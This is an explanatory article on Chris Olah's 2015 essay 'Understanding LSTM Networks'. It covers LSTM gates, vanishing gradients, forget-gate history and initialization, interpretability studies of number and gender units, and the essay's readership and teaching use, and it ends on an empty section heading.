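# "Understanding LSTM Networks": Chris Olah's 2015 essay and its influence

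## What does the essay explain, and how?

Chris Olah, who then worked at Google, posted the essay *Understanding LSTM Networks* on his blog on 27 August 2015. It explains the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for sequences such as text and speech, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) introduced in *Long Short-Term Memory*. By 2015, nearly all the notable results from neural networks for sequences came from LSTMs, including results in speech recognition, translation and image captioning.

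The essay is short and requires little mathematics. It begins with a few paragraphs on simpler networks and where they fail. Olah writes that LSTMs "look pretty intimidating" as a set of equations, so he explains a single diagram of the network one operation at a time. The essay then covers some variants of the design and ends by pointing to attention, a mechanism that lets a network look up relevant items directly from a larger collection at each step.

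### Recurrent networks and the unrolled chain

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies a vector (a list of numbers) by a table of adjustable numbers called weights. It then adds another adjustable number, called a bias, to each result and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the right answers.

A standard neural network carries nothing over from one input to the next. Olah gives the example of classifying what kind of event is happening at each moment in a film, where information about earlier events would help. One workaround is to feed the network a sliding window of recent items, but as *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) points out, a model with a fixed window can never answer a question about an item just outside it.

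A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and passes a summary of what it has read to the next step. The summary is a vector, the hidden state h. In the plainest version a single layer computes it:

h = tanh(W · [h_prev, x] + b)

Here x is the current item as a vector, h_prev is the hidden state from the previous step, and the square brackets join the two into one longer vector. W holds the weights and b holds the biases. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between -1 and 1. The network uses the same W and b at every step, however long the sequence.

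Olah first draws this network as a box with a loop, concedes that the loop looks mysterious, and then unrolls it. For a ten-word sentence, the unrolled drawing has ten copies of the same box in a row. The first copy takes the first word as input and passes its hidden state to the second copy, which also takes the second word, and so on. The network is unchanged, but it now looks like an ordinary deep network with one layer per word, all the layers sharing their weights. The drawing also makes clear how to train it. Backpropagation, the usual training method, finds how much each weight contributed to the error at the output by working backwards through the layers, which in an unrolled RNN means backwards through the sentence.

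### Short gaps, long gaps and the vanishing gradient

Olah explains that whether the chain carries information from early words to late ones depends on the distance between them. He illustrates this with two examples involving a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it.

In "the clouds are in the sky", the last word is easy to predict because the clue, "clouds", is only a few words back. In "I grew up in France… I speak fluent French", the nearby words indicate only that a language comes next. To predict which language, the network needs "France", which could be any distance back. Plain RNNs can learn to use nearby clues, but they become unable to as the gap between the clue and the predicted word grows.

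In principle, a person could choose an RNN's weights by hand so that it solved toy problems with long gaps, but training doesn't find those weights. Olah cites Hochreiter's 1991 thesis and a 1994 paper by Bengio and colleagues for the reason, but doesn't explain it himself. A reader needs a little more explanation to see why an LSTM has the parts it has.

A weight's training signal is its gradient, which measures how much the error would change if the weight changed slightly. For the network to learn that "France" matters, the error at "French" has to travel back through every step in between. Each step multiplies the signal by a factor. In a network with one hidden unit, that factor is the unit's weight on its own previous value, times the slope of the curve at that point. If the factor is 0.9 at every step, only about 0.5% of the signal remains after 50 steps, an effect called the vanishing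 gradient.

With a factor of 1.1, the same 50 steps would make the signal about 117 times larger. Exploding gradients also wreck training, but they have a simple remedy. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) proposes scaling the gradient down whenever it passes a threshold. A signal that has nearly vanished is harder to repair. The usual curves tend to shrink the signal, because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1 and the slope of the sigmoid, a similar curve that runs from 0 to 1, never exceeds a quarter. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber worked out that with sigmoid units the error tends to vanish as long as the weights stay below 4 in absolute value. Larger weights don't generally help, since they push the units to the flat ends of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows.

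In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) give a reason to doubt that better settings would let a plain RNN escape the problem. They trained a single recurrent neuron to store one bit of information, set in the first few steps, while random noise came in for the rest of the sequence. With a large enough weight on its own previous value, the neuron can settle into one of two stable states, and small noise can't push it out. But as they made the sequences longer, training hardly ever succeeded. They then proved, for a general class of such systems, that the stability that protects a stored bit from noise also makes the gradient through the stored state shrink exponentially with time, which blocks the signal needed for training.

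Meanwhile, the gradient from nearby words arrives at nearly full strength and dominates the adjustments. In the French example, the network would learn to expect the name of a language after "I speak fluent", but would learn almost nothing from "France".

### The cell state and its gates

An LSTM is also a chain of identical modules, but each module has four layers instead of the one in a plain RNN. It also passes two vectors along the chain instead of one: the hidden state h, which a plain RNN also has, and the cell state C, which is the network's memory.

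Olah calls the cell state the key to the whole design and compares it to a conveyor belt. It runs straight along the chain, and information can ride on it from step to step unchanged. The contrast with the plain RNN is worth spelling out. There, every number in the hidden state goes through the weights and the tanh curve at every step, so keeping one number steady for 50 steps takes a delicate balance of weights. On the belt a number stays as it is unless something acts on it, and only two things can: scaling and addition. (The training signal gets an easier route back along the same belt.)

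Gates do the scaling by multiplying each component of a vector by the matching output of a sigmoid layer, which lies between 0 and 1. A 0 blocks the component, a 1 lets it through whole, and anything in between lets through a fraction. If the vector is (4, 7, -2) and the layer's outputs are (1, 0, 0.5), the result is (4, 0, -1). Gates allow fractions because backpropagation uses slopes to train the network, and a switch with only two positions would have no slope.

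An LSTM has three gates. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state stays, the input gate how much new content goes in, and the output gate how much of the memory reaches the rest of the network. A fourth layer, which uses tanh, produces the new content. *Long Short-term Memory RNN* (2021), a later tutorial, makes explicit that each of the four is a small one-layer network with its own weights. An LSTM therefore has four times as many weights and biases as a plain RNN of the same size, which needs only one such layer. With 100 numbers in the hidden state and 50 in each input, the LSTM has 60,400 and the plain RNN has 15,100.

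Olah explains the forget gate first, although it was the last of the three gates to be invented. The 1997 design had only input and output gates, and its memory could add new content but not clear out the old. Felix Gers and colleagues added the forget gate in 2000 so that a network running continuously could clear its memory. Setting the forget gate to 1 at every step reproduces the earlier design.

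### One step, worked through

Olah then follows the cell through a single step in four stages: forget, write, update, and output. The example is again a language model, whose cell state might include the gender of the current subject so that the model can choose the right pronoun. At the output stage, the example shifts from gender to whether the subject is singular or plural, because a verb may come next and would have to agree with the subject.

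To make the arithmetic easier to follow, this example uses one number in the cell state to track whether the subject is singular (negative) or plural (positive) throughout the text "The key is old, but the cabinets by the window are new." The values below are invented for illustration.

The model has read as far as "but the". The subject so far has been "key", so the component is at -0.9. The next word is "cabinets", a new, plural subject.

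The forget gate comes first:

f = σ(W_f · [h_prev, x] + b_f)

The symbol σ is the sigmoid function. The layer takes in the previous hidden state and the current word, and outputs a number f between 0 and 1 for each component of the cell state. When a new subject appears, it no longer matters whether the old one was singular or plural, so a well-trained network would set f close to 0, say 0.05, for the component that stores this information.

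The write stage needs two layers:

i = σ(W_i · [h_prev, x] + b_i)

candidate = tanh(W_C · [h_prev, x] + b_C)

The candidate values are the new content that could go into the memory. They range from -1 to 1, so they can raise or lower a component. The input gate i sets how much of each candidate value goes in. For "cabinets", say the candidate is 0.9 (plural) and i = 0.95.

The tanh layer writes to the memory through a gate, for a reason Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave in 1997. Without a gate, the same incoming weight has to both store relevant inputs and keep out irrelevant ones, so it receives conflicting updates during training. A separate gate removes this conflict because its value can depend on the context.

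At the update stage the cell state itself changes:

C = f · C_prev + i · candidate

These multiplications work component by component. For this component, C = 0.05 × (-0.9) + 0.95 × 0.9 = -0.045 + 0.855 = 0.81. The memory has switched from singular to plural in one step, with only a negligible trace of "key" left.

The last stage is the output:

o = σ(W_o · [h_prev, x] + b_o)

h = o · tanh(C)

A verb may come next, so it is useful to pass on whether the subject is singular or plural. With o = 0.9, h = 0.9 × tanh(0.81), or about 0.60. This value goes to the part of the model that predicts the next word and to the next step in the chain, where all four layers use it as input.

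The tanh in the last equation squashes the cell state into the range from -1 to 1 before it reaches the output. The stored cell state can grow beyond that range, because additions can accumulate when both f and i stay near 1 for several steps. In *LSTM*, a large comparison of LSTM designs, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) suspect that without the squashing, an unbounded cell state would spread through the network and destabilise learning. The output gate keeps a stored value from disturbing the rest of the network when it isn't needed.

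The more revealing case is "window", three words later, a singular noun right before the verb. A model that went by the nearest noun would write "is". But "window" isn't the subject, and the gates can detect this because one of their inputs is the previous hidden state, which can carry information about the word "by". Suppose the component is still 0.81, f = 0.98, i = 0.02 and the candidate is -0.9. Then C = 0.98 × 0.81 + 0.02 × (-0.9), or about 0.78. The candidate is strongly singular, but the memory barely changes because the input gate is almost shut. With the output gate at 0.9 again, h is about 0.59, which is still plainly plural, so the model writes "are".

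The memory leaks slightly. If the model processed a run of singular nouns with exactly these gate values, the component would turn negative at the 32nd noun, but most sentences have fewer singular nouns than that.

### The variants

Olah describes the design above as "a pretty normal LSTM" and adds that almost every paper seems to use a slightly different version. The essay redraws the diagram for three of these versions.

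Peephole connections give the gates the cell state as an input, alongside the hidden state and the current input. In a standard LSTM, the gates receive information about the cell state only through the hidden state, so how much reaches them depends on how open the output gate was at the previous step. This is awkward for a network that has to count time steps without producing output and then respond at the right moment. Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber (2002), in *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks*, found that an LSTM with peepholes could learn to distinguish 50-step intervals between spikes from 49-step intervals.

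Coupling the forget and input gates replaces two layers with one by setting f = 1 - i, so the network writes to a component exactly as much as it erases. The invented numbers in the worked example happen to fit this rule (0.05 and 0.95, then 0.98 and 0.02), so a coupled LSTM could have produced the same result with a quarter fewer weights. But it can't add to a component while keeping all of the old value, which a counter needs to do.

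The gated recurrent unit (GRU) goes further and merges the cell state with the hidden state. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, designed it as a simpler relative of the LSTM for scoring phrases in English-to-French translation. Its update gate z does the coupled job, mixing old state and new content:

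h = z · h_prev + (1 - z) · candidate

A second gate, the reset gate, lets the network ignore parts of the old state when it computes the new content. There is no output gate, so the unit outputs its whole memory at every step. Cho and colleagues also tried an ordinary tanh unit without gates in preliminary experiments, but got no meaningful result.

Olah cites two studies on which version works best. Jozefowicz and colleagues tested more than ten thousand RNN designs and found some that beat the LSTM on certain tasks. Greff and colleagues compared a standard LSTM with eight variants, each with a single change, in 5,400 training trials on speech, handwriting and music. None of the variants was a significant improvement. Neither coupling the gates nor removing the standard version's peepholes significantly changed average performance on any of the three tasks. Olah's "normal" LSTM has no peepholes,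 so it counts as one of the variants in that comparison.

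## Is the explanation right, and what does it leave out?

Olah's diagrams and equations describe the standard LSTM correctly, but *Understanding LSTM Networks* makes a doubtful claim before presenting them. After describing how plain RNNs fail to connect "France" with "French" across a long gap, Olah writes, "Thankfully, LSTMs don't have this problem!", and adds that remembering information for long periods is "practically their default behavior". Both statements are about what a network can learn, so checking them requires following the training signal backwards. The essay only follows the LSTM forwards, from input to output.

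### How the training signal travels back

In a plain RNN the signal passes through the weights and the slope of a curve at every step, and usually shrinks. The LSTM's update rule gives it a second route:

C = f · C_prev + i · candidate

Suppose C_prev changes by a tiny amount while the gates and the candidate stay as they are. Then C changes by f times that amount, with no weights and no curve in between. Going back one step therefore multiplies the signal by f, and going back k steps multiplies it by k forget-gate values in a row:

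gradient of C at step t with respect to C at step t-k = f_t · f_(t-1) · … · f_(t-k+1)

Each component of the cell state has its own product. If the forget gate had the same value at every step, this much of the signal would survive:

| Forget gate | Bias that gives this value | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.001 | effectively 0 |
| 0.73 | 1 | 0.04 | effectively 0 |
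| 0.88 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.000003 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

(The bias column assumes that the weighted inputs to the gate add up to about zero, as they roughly do at the start of training.)

Gradients can vanish in an LSTM too. But unlike a plain RNN, an LSTM can control how quickly they do, because it can learn to keep a particular gate near 1 for as long as a piece of information matters.

Besides the direct route, error signals can travel back through indirect ones, which are included in the full backward equations given by Greff and colleagues. A change in C alters the hidden state, which feeds all four layers at the next step. Signals on these indirect routes pass through weights and activation functions, so they can shrink or explode as in a plain RNN. The original training method cut these routes off and sent only the cell's own error back through time.

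Under the same equations, the gates also scale the error during training, which the essay doesn't mention. In Olah's example, the output gate and the slope of tanh scale the error at "French" as it enters the cell state. The forget gates scale it on the way back to "France", where the input gate scales it again before it reaches the weights that produced the candidate. If the input gate was almost shut at "France", the error barely changes those weights.

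### The first LSTM had no forget gate

Olah's claim fits Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 network rather well. They built its memory cell around a unit whose connection to itself had a fixed weight of 1.0, which they called the "constant error carrousel". The cell had no forget gate, so every factor in the product is exactly 1 and the signal on the direct route never decays. On artificial tasks, the network learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

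Olah's diagrams include the forget gate, which the 1997 LSTM lacked. In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) found that on a continuous stream of input, the cell state of the 1997 design could grow without limit until the network broke down. The 1997 LSTM and every other algorithm they tried failed on continuous versions of some standard benchmark problems, but an LSTM with forget gates solved them easily.

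Olah credits Hochreiter and Schmidhuber with introducing LSTMs and lists Gers and Cummins in a footnote among the contributors to the modern version, without mentioning their work on the forget gate. That gate put a factor below 1 back into the gradient, a trade-off that readers have no reason to suspect if they think the gate was part of the original design.

Adding a forget gate usually helped, even though it replaced a perfect gradient path with a leaky one. In *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) removed the gates one at a time and retrained the network. One task was to read two numbers of up to eight digits, with random distractor characters mixed in, and write out their sum or difference. Without a forget gate, accuracy fell from 89% to 29%, the same as a plain RNN. But removing the forget gate made little difference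 when the task was predicting the next word of news text.

### Why practitioners raise the forget bias

According to Jozefowicz and colleagues, most people who trained LSTMs started from small random weights. The sum going into the forget gate's sigmoid is then close to zero, so the gate sits near 0.5 and the LSTM forgets quickly by default, with the signal roughly halving at every step.

Training can push the gate up, and on many problems it does. But when the gaps are long, the problem is circular. To learn that a gate should stay open for 50 steps, the network needs an error signal that has crossed those 50 steps. With the gate at 0.5, the signal on the direct route halves at each step, so less than one part in a million billion arrives.

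The remedy is to set the forget gate's bias to 1 or 2 before training, so that the gate starts out mostly open. Gers and colleagues had suggested this in 2000, but Jozefowicz and colleagues found that many practitioners didn't know about it. In their tests, a bias of 1 raised accuracy modestly, from 89.2% to 90.2% on the arithmetic task and from 42.5% to 44.4% on predicting the next character of artificial XML. They recommended it for every LSTM, and warned that without it one might wrongly conclude that LSTMs can't learn long-range links. Olah cites their paper for its search through ten thousand designs but leaves out this advice, which is probably more useful to someone about to build an LSTM.

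A forget-gate bias of 1 is only a partial fix. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Warp Time?*, note that a forget gate with value f holds information for roughly 1/(1 - f) steps. That is 2 steps at a bias of 0 (f = 0.5), about 4 at a bias of 1 and about 8 at a bias of 2. They propose estimating the longest gap T that the task is likely to contain, then setting each forget bias to the logarithm of a random number between 1 and T - 1. Each input bias is the negative of the corresponding forget bias. Different components therefore begin with different memory spans. On artificial tasks with gaps of hundreds or thousands of steps, this initialization clearly beat the standard one in all but one setting, where both did well. On tasks where short gaps dominated, it helped slightly or not at all.

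Tallec and Ollivier also offer a reason for having gates, which Olah introduces only as a way to regulate the memory. Repeating every letter of a text four times makes it no harder in principle, but a plain RNN of a given size may no longer be able to learn it. Tallec and Ollivier proved that a recurrent network needs something like a gate to handle arbitrary stretching of time, meaning a learned quantity that sets how fast each unit's memory changes. The update they derive is close to that of an LSTM with coupled forget and input gates. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018) removed every gate from the LSTM except the forget gate and set the biases by Tallec and Ollivier's method. The resulting network outperformed the standard LSTM on several benchmark datasets.

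### How far back did trained LSTMs look?

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured what LSTM language models had learned, rather than what they could learn. They trained a three-layer network on two standard collections, the Penn Treebank (about 0.9 million words of *Wall Street Journal* articles) and WikiText-2 (about 2.1 million words of Wikipedia). At test time, they altered the preceding text and recorded how much the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, increased.

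When the network received only the last 150 words on the Penn Treebank, or the last 250 on WikiText-2, its perplexity was 1% higher than with the entire preceding text. On average, it used about 200 words of context, far more than a sentence. It used only the last 10 words to predict determiners such as "the", but more than 200 to predict rare words.

But the network used distant words differently from near ones. Shuffling the words more than 50 back made no difference to its predictions. Replacing those words with random text made the predictions worse, so the network was still using information about which words had occurred. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that it kept rough information about the topic. They also tested how well it predicted words whose only earlier appearances were more than 50 words back. Deleting those appearances raised perplexity on such words by 2%, and deleting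 all the distant text raised it by 12%.

For Olah's example, this suggests that an LSTM that read "France" 100 words ago would predict "French" mainly if the passage as a whole was about France. If that one mention were the only clue, the LSTM might well fail to predict it.

200 words may not be a hard limit of the design, for two reasons. First, the network had never seen altered text in training, so unfamiliar input may account for part of the drop in performance. When another group trained an LSTM on short contexts from the start, limiting it to 13 words raised perplexity by only about 8%, compared with 25% in this experiment. Second, training usually sent the error back about 70 steps at a time, yet the network used context from further away than that. Varying that length, or the size of the network, didn't change how its use of context fell off with distance.

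### Does the cell state hold number and gender?

Olah's example of a cell state that tracks the subject's gender or number was an untested guess. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues looked for this kind of information inside a trained network.

Their network had two layers of 650 units and had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, with no special training in grammar. They gave it the beginnings of sentences such as "The boy near the cars…" and checked whether it gave "greets" a higher probability than "greet". Some sentences had nothing between the subject and verb, some had adverbs there, and some had a second noun whose number either matched the subject's or differed from it. Each version of each sentence type had 600 examples. They then repeated the tests 1,300 times, each time fixing the activity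 of a different unit at zero. This method, called ablation, shows what a network can no longer do without that unit.

Only two units consistently brought accuracy down to around chance, 50%, on the harder sentences. Both were in the second layer.

| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet… | 100% | – | – |
| The boys near the car greet… | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
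| The boy near the cars greets… | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet… | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets… | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |

(A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.)

Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. On natural sentences from a corpus, losing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while losing unit 988 had no comparable effect.

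The gates of these two units behaved much as in Olah's walk-through. At the subject, the forget gate dropped to clear the old content, and the input gate opened to write the new number. Over the following words, the forget gate stayed near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the second noun couldn't overwrite the first. The output gate opened just before the verb. However, the input gate didn't close completely on the word right after the subject, as it would in the ideal sequence. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

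They also found that another unit, number 1150, drove the gates. Its activity rose between the subject and its verb and dropped right after the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between. It had unusually strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and strong negative connections to their input gates, so while it was active, the number units kept their stored content and blocked new content. Here the gates depend on whether the verb is still to come, and the previous hidden state carries that information.

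The guess holds less well over short distances. When the verb came directly after the subject, or after one or two adverbs, removing any single unit did no harm. Without using the two number units, the researchers could still read the subject's number from the rest of the network until the next noun arrived, after which they read that noun's number instead. They identified ten such short-range units, and removing all ten together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences. The idea that one component stores one fact therefore fits the long-distance cases, but the network also has a more spread-out mechanism that follows the most recent noun.

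Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested Olah's original example, gender, in another study, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They used Italian, where adjectives agree with the subject's gender, as in "il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" (the boy next to the woman is short). They analysed 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Removing the three most important units brought accuracy close to chance when the two nouns differed in gender, with averages of 56% for masculine subjects and 52% for feminine ones. In the network they examined most closely, the top gender unit was positive for feminine subjects and negative for masculine ones, and it held its value past the second noun. The same network had a number unit that was negative for singular and positive for plural, so the sign of one unit represented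 what the English network had used two units to represent.

This is grammatical gender in adjectives, and Olah had English pronouns in mind, so it supports the guess by analogy. The networks may also rely partly on articles. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2022), in *Do LSTMs See Gender?*, tested gender agreement in French with a second noun of the other gender in between. Accuracy on adjectives was 91% for singular phrases, where "le" or "la" shows the gender, and 86% for plural ones, where "les" doesn't. They didn't look at single units.

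The results from the Italian networks also show a gap in Olah's rule of thumb that a network should forget the old subject when a new one appears. In "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids…", the new subject, "girl", appears before the verb of the old one, "son". The networks retained "son" and handled "avoids" fairly well, but they had too few long-range units to store "girl" reliably too. When the two subjects differed in number, the networks' accuracy on the inner verb (here "loves") fell below chance. Italian speakers also found the inner verb harder, but their accuracy stayed above chance.

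These results describe LSTM language models from roughly 2018 to 2022, and more than one group has found unit-level evidence on grammatical number. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) searched for units automatically instead of ablating them one by one. They too found that number agreement in LSTMs depended on a small set of units, and they detected no other role for those units.

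### What the essay was for

Olah said he hoped to make the equations "a bit more approachable", so leaving out training was reasonable. The backward equations are longer than the forward ones, and a reader who doesn't yet know what the forget gate does has little use for its derivative. The guess about number and gender also worked as a teaching example, and it turned out to be more accurate than it needed to be for that purpose.

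The sentence about LSTMs not having the problem is harder to excuse on these grounds. Olah could have written that LSTMs have it much less, provided the forget gate stays open, without making the essay harder to follow. Anyone who programs an LSTM from the essay's equations with small random weights will get a network that starts out forgetting half its memory at every step, and the essay gives no hint about why that network struggles with long gaps.

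Other tutorials fill these gaps but use more mathematics. Ralf Staudemeyer and Eric Morris, in *Understanding LSTM* (2019), build up from single neurons through backpropagation to the 1997 cell and its later additions, so the forget gate appears in historical order. Alex Sherstinsky's *Fundamentals of Recurrent Neural Network (RNN) and Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) Network* (2018) derives the RNN from differential equations, works through its training problems and then turns it into an LSTM one argument at a time. Edwin Chen's *Exploring LSTMs* (2017) is closer to Olah's informal style but presents the design as something readers could have come up with themselves.

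## How widely has the essay been read, taught and translated?

The best figure for the essay's readership comes from Olah himself. In an August 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he said that his LSTM tutorial was the most-read thing he had written and that people had read it "several million times". If "several" means three, that is an average of about 1,400 readings a day for six years.

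Olah mentioned the number in passing and didn't give its source. It probably comes from visits to his blog, which would count repeat readers more than once and include people who left after the first diagram. It would also leave out people who found the explanation in a translation, a saved copy or a lecture. "Millions" is probably the right order of magnitude, but the figure isn't reliable enough for a more precise estimate.

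### Why one explanation gets most of the readers

Olah brought up the figure to make a point about explanations in general. Improving most things brings diminishing returns, but a better explanation is worth more to each reader and also attracts more readers. Olah argued that once an explanation beats every existing alternative, its readership can jump from a hundred or a thousand to a million. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that this happens because it becomes "the default reference that everyone's going to read", and Olah agreed. At that scale, tiny improvements matter. In Olah's example, saving a million readers one second each saves 278 hours, or about seven working weeks.

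Olah made a related argument about whole fields. If everyone in a field explains their own work and tries to understand everyone else's, a field of 100 people needs 100 explanations but 9,900 acts of understanding. A field of 1,000 needs 1,000 explanations and 999,000 acts of understanding. Extra effort spent on explaining therefore saves readers far more effort. Olah thinks the effort of understanding everyone else's work limits how large a field can grow before it splits into specialties whose members can't follow each other.

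Olah once blamed the shortage of good explanations on academia's failure to give credit for them, and he helped found the journal *Distill* partly to fix that. By 2021 he had largely given up this theory. He now thought the main reason was that good explanations are hard to write, and that the people who write them do so out of a strong personal drive. A tutorial that takes five times the effort of a typical paper is a poor way to earn credit, even if it earns as much. This may partly explain why a 2015 blog post remained the default LSTM tutorial for so long, even though a better one could greatly benefit readers.

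The argument fits the essay's history, but it doesn't show that the essay became widely read because of its quality alone. People also link to a default reference because other people do, so an early lead tends to grow. Still, at least one lecturer seems to have compared the alternatives and preferred Olah's essay. A set of LSTM slides from IIT Kanpur lists it first among the references, followed by four other online tutorials or the sites that host them, and takes its headings from Olah, including "Step-by-Step LSTM Walk Through".

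### Early help from Google

Google's research account, Google AI, shared the essay on Google+. A personal archive dates the post to 27 August 2015, the day the essay appeared. The post mostly reworded Olah's introduction and called him a "Google intern". Olah told 80,000 Hours that the internship lasted two years. He worked at Google Brain, then a group of about 30 people, and spent much of his time writing blog posts about machine learning.

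A second link, which probably lasted longer, came from TensorFlow, the machine learning software Google released in November 2015. The first sentence of its tutorial for programmers, *Recurrent Neural Networks*, linked to Olah's essay as "this great article". The tutorial shows how to train an LSTM to predict the next word on the Penn Treebank, but its code uses the LSTM cell as a ready-made component and its text never explains the gates. Readers who wanted to know what the cell did needed the essay or another source.

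It's unclear how many readers the two links brought. Both came from Olah's employer, so they are weak evidence of what outsiders thought of the essay. But they put it in front of programmers at the moment those programmers needed an explanation.

### In the classroom

University lecturers outside Google soon began teaching from the essay. Five months after it appeared, *Recurrent Neural Networks II* (Leibe, 2016), a lecture in an advanced machine learning course at RWTH Aachen in Germany, used it as the main material on LSTMs rather than as further reading. Seven consecutive slides follow Olah's order, from the chain of repeating modules to the output gate, and each credits him. They keep his conveyor belt analogy and his example about the gender of the subject.

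Other courses point students to the essay. Lampos's University College London lecture *Recurrent Neural Networks* lists it as additional material, next to a paper by Pascanu and colleagues on the difficulty of training such networks. The lecture relies on a 2023 textbook draft, so it dates from 2023 or later. Stanford's CS379C and a machine learning course at Northeastern University both host copies of the essay.

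Lecturers were still using the essay ten years after it was published. Gardos (2025) lists it first in the references for *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a lecture in the deep learning course DS542, ahead of a chapter from a standard textbook. Hashimoto credits it for the picture of an LSTM on two slides of *LSTM RNNs and Neural Machine Translation*, a lecture in Stanford's winter 2025 language-processing course, CS224n.

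Hashimoto's lecture also covers much of what the essay leaves out. Hashimoto credits Gers and colleagues with the forget gate, covers vanishing gradients before introducing the LSTM, and estimates that in practice an LSTM preserves information for about 100 steps, compared with about 7 for a plain RNN. Olah's claim that LSTMs "don't have this problem" is less misleading in a course like this because the lecturer has already corrected it.

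There is less evidence for 2026. The *Lectures* schedule for DL4DS, the course that Gardos taught, still includes a session on recurrent networks but doesn't show a reading list for it. Mueller's *Neural Sequence Modeling* (2026), from Boston University, explains the gates one at a time, much as Olah does, but doesn't mention the essay.

Batra (2026) doesn't name the essay either in *RNNs, LSTMs & GRUs*, a lecture for IIT Gandhinagar in India, but calls the cell state a "conveyor belt" several times and works through an example in which the memory changes from a plural subject to a singular one. Both the metaphor and the grammatical example are in Olah's essay, so students can learn his explanation of the LSTM without hearing of him. Batra may have taken both from the essay or from one of the many lectures and tutorials that repeat them.

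This evidence shows that the essay reached classrooms in several countries over about a decade, but not what share of deep learning courses used it. Measuring that would require a survey that included courses that didn't use it.

### Translations, citations and a famous reading list

A Chinese translation is also available on the blogging site Cnblogs. It shows Olah's English next to the Chinese, so readers can catch mistakes. For example, Olah's "And they certainly are used!", about recurrent networks in practice, becomes something like "Of course, they are also usable". The translation keeps "RNN" and "LSTM" in English.

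Citation counts, the usual measure of academic influence, work badly for a blog post. An index has to match different references to the same work, which is easier for journal articles because they have a fixed title, an author list and an identifier. References to the essay vary widely. In his slides, Gardos calls it "Understanding LSTMs, Colah's blog" in one place and credits "C. Colah", after the blog's name, in another. Lampos gives only a web address under the label "LSTMs". ML Anthology, an online bibliography, does have an entry for *Understanding LSTM Networks*, classed as a blog post. Olah never wrote an abstract, so the entry uses the essay's opening paragraphs as one.

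An index can also overcount citations, for example by counting the preprint and the published version of the same citing paper separately. Even a perfect count would miss most of the essay's use. Students and programmers rarely write papers, and a researcher who learned about LSTMs from Olah will usually cite Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, because convention credits the inventors. A low count would therefore be weak evidence that few people read the essay, and some of the citations in a high count would come from people who only borrowed a figure.

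Some of the essay's more recent reputation comes from a reading list attributed to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The programmer John Carmack has confirmed that Sutskever gave him a list of about 40 papers when Carmack was starting to study AI. A list of only 27 items, including Olah's essay, later circulated online as that list, but its contents remain unconfirmed.

Sutskever, who worked at Google in 2015, certainly knew the essay, because Olah thanks him in the acknowledgements for feedback on it. That makes its place on the list plausible, but it would also make the essay an obvious choice for anyone reconstructing the list from memory or guesswork. Neither man has confirmed that Sutskever recommended it to Carmack, so that claim is best avoided for now.

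### The next big step

Olah ended the essay by asking whether another step as big as the LSTM would follow. He reported a common opinion among researchers that attention would be that step. His example was an RNN that writes image captions and can look at a different part of the image for each word.

Hashimoto describes attention as a weighted average that works like a soft lookup. In the French example, the network makes a vector called a query from its current state and scores it against a vector for each earlier word. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose "France" scores 4 and two other words score 1 each. The weights are then about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and the network receives a blend that consists almost entirely of "France". This works the same way whether "France"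 was five words back or 500. In an LSTM, by contrast, every forget gate in between could erase some of the information.

The forecast was right about attention, but Olah pictured it as an addition to recurrent networks. He expected the coming years to be even more exciting for these networks, and for a while they were. Hashimoto traces the change through WMT, an annual conference and competition in machine translation. In 2014, none of the systems used neural networks for the whole task. In 2016, recurrent systems won, and the summary report contained the term "RNN" 44 times. The essay came out between those two competitions, just as many people suddenly needed to understand LSTMs, and this timing probably explains much of its success.

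In 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper by mostly Google researchers, introduced the Transformer, which kept attention and dropped recurrence. The 2019 WMT report contained "RNN" 7 times and "Transformer" 105 times.

Besides its advantage in memory, the Transformer was much faster to train. An RNN can't compute its hidden state for one word until it has finished the word before, so training on a 1,000-word passage takes 1,000 steps in sequence. Graphics processors, the chips that most researchers use for training, are fast because they do many calculations at once, so working through the words one by one leaves much of their capacity idle. A Transformer can process all 1,000 words in parallel during training, which made very large training sets practical.

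### What the essay is read for now

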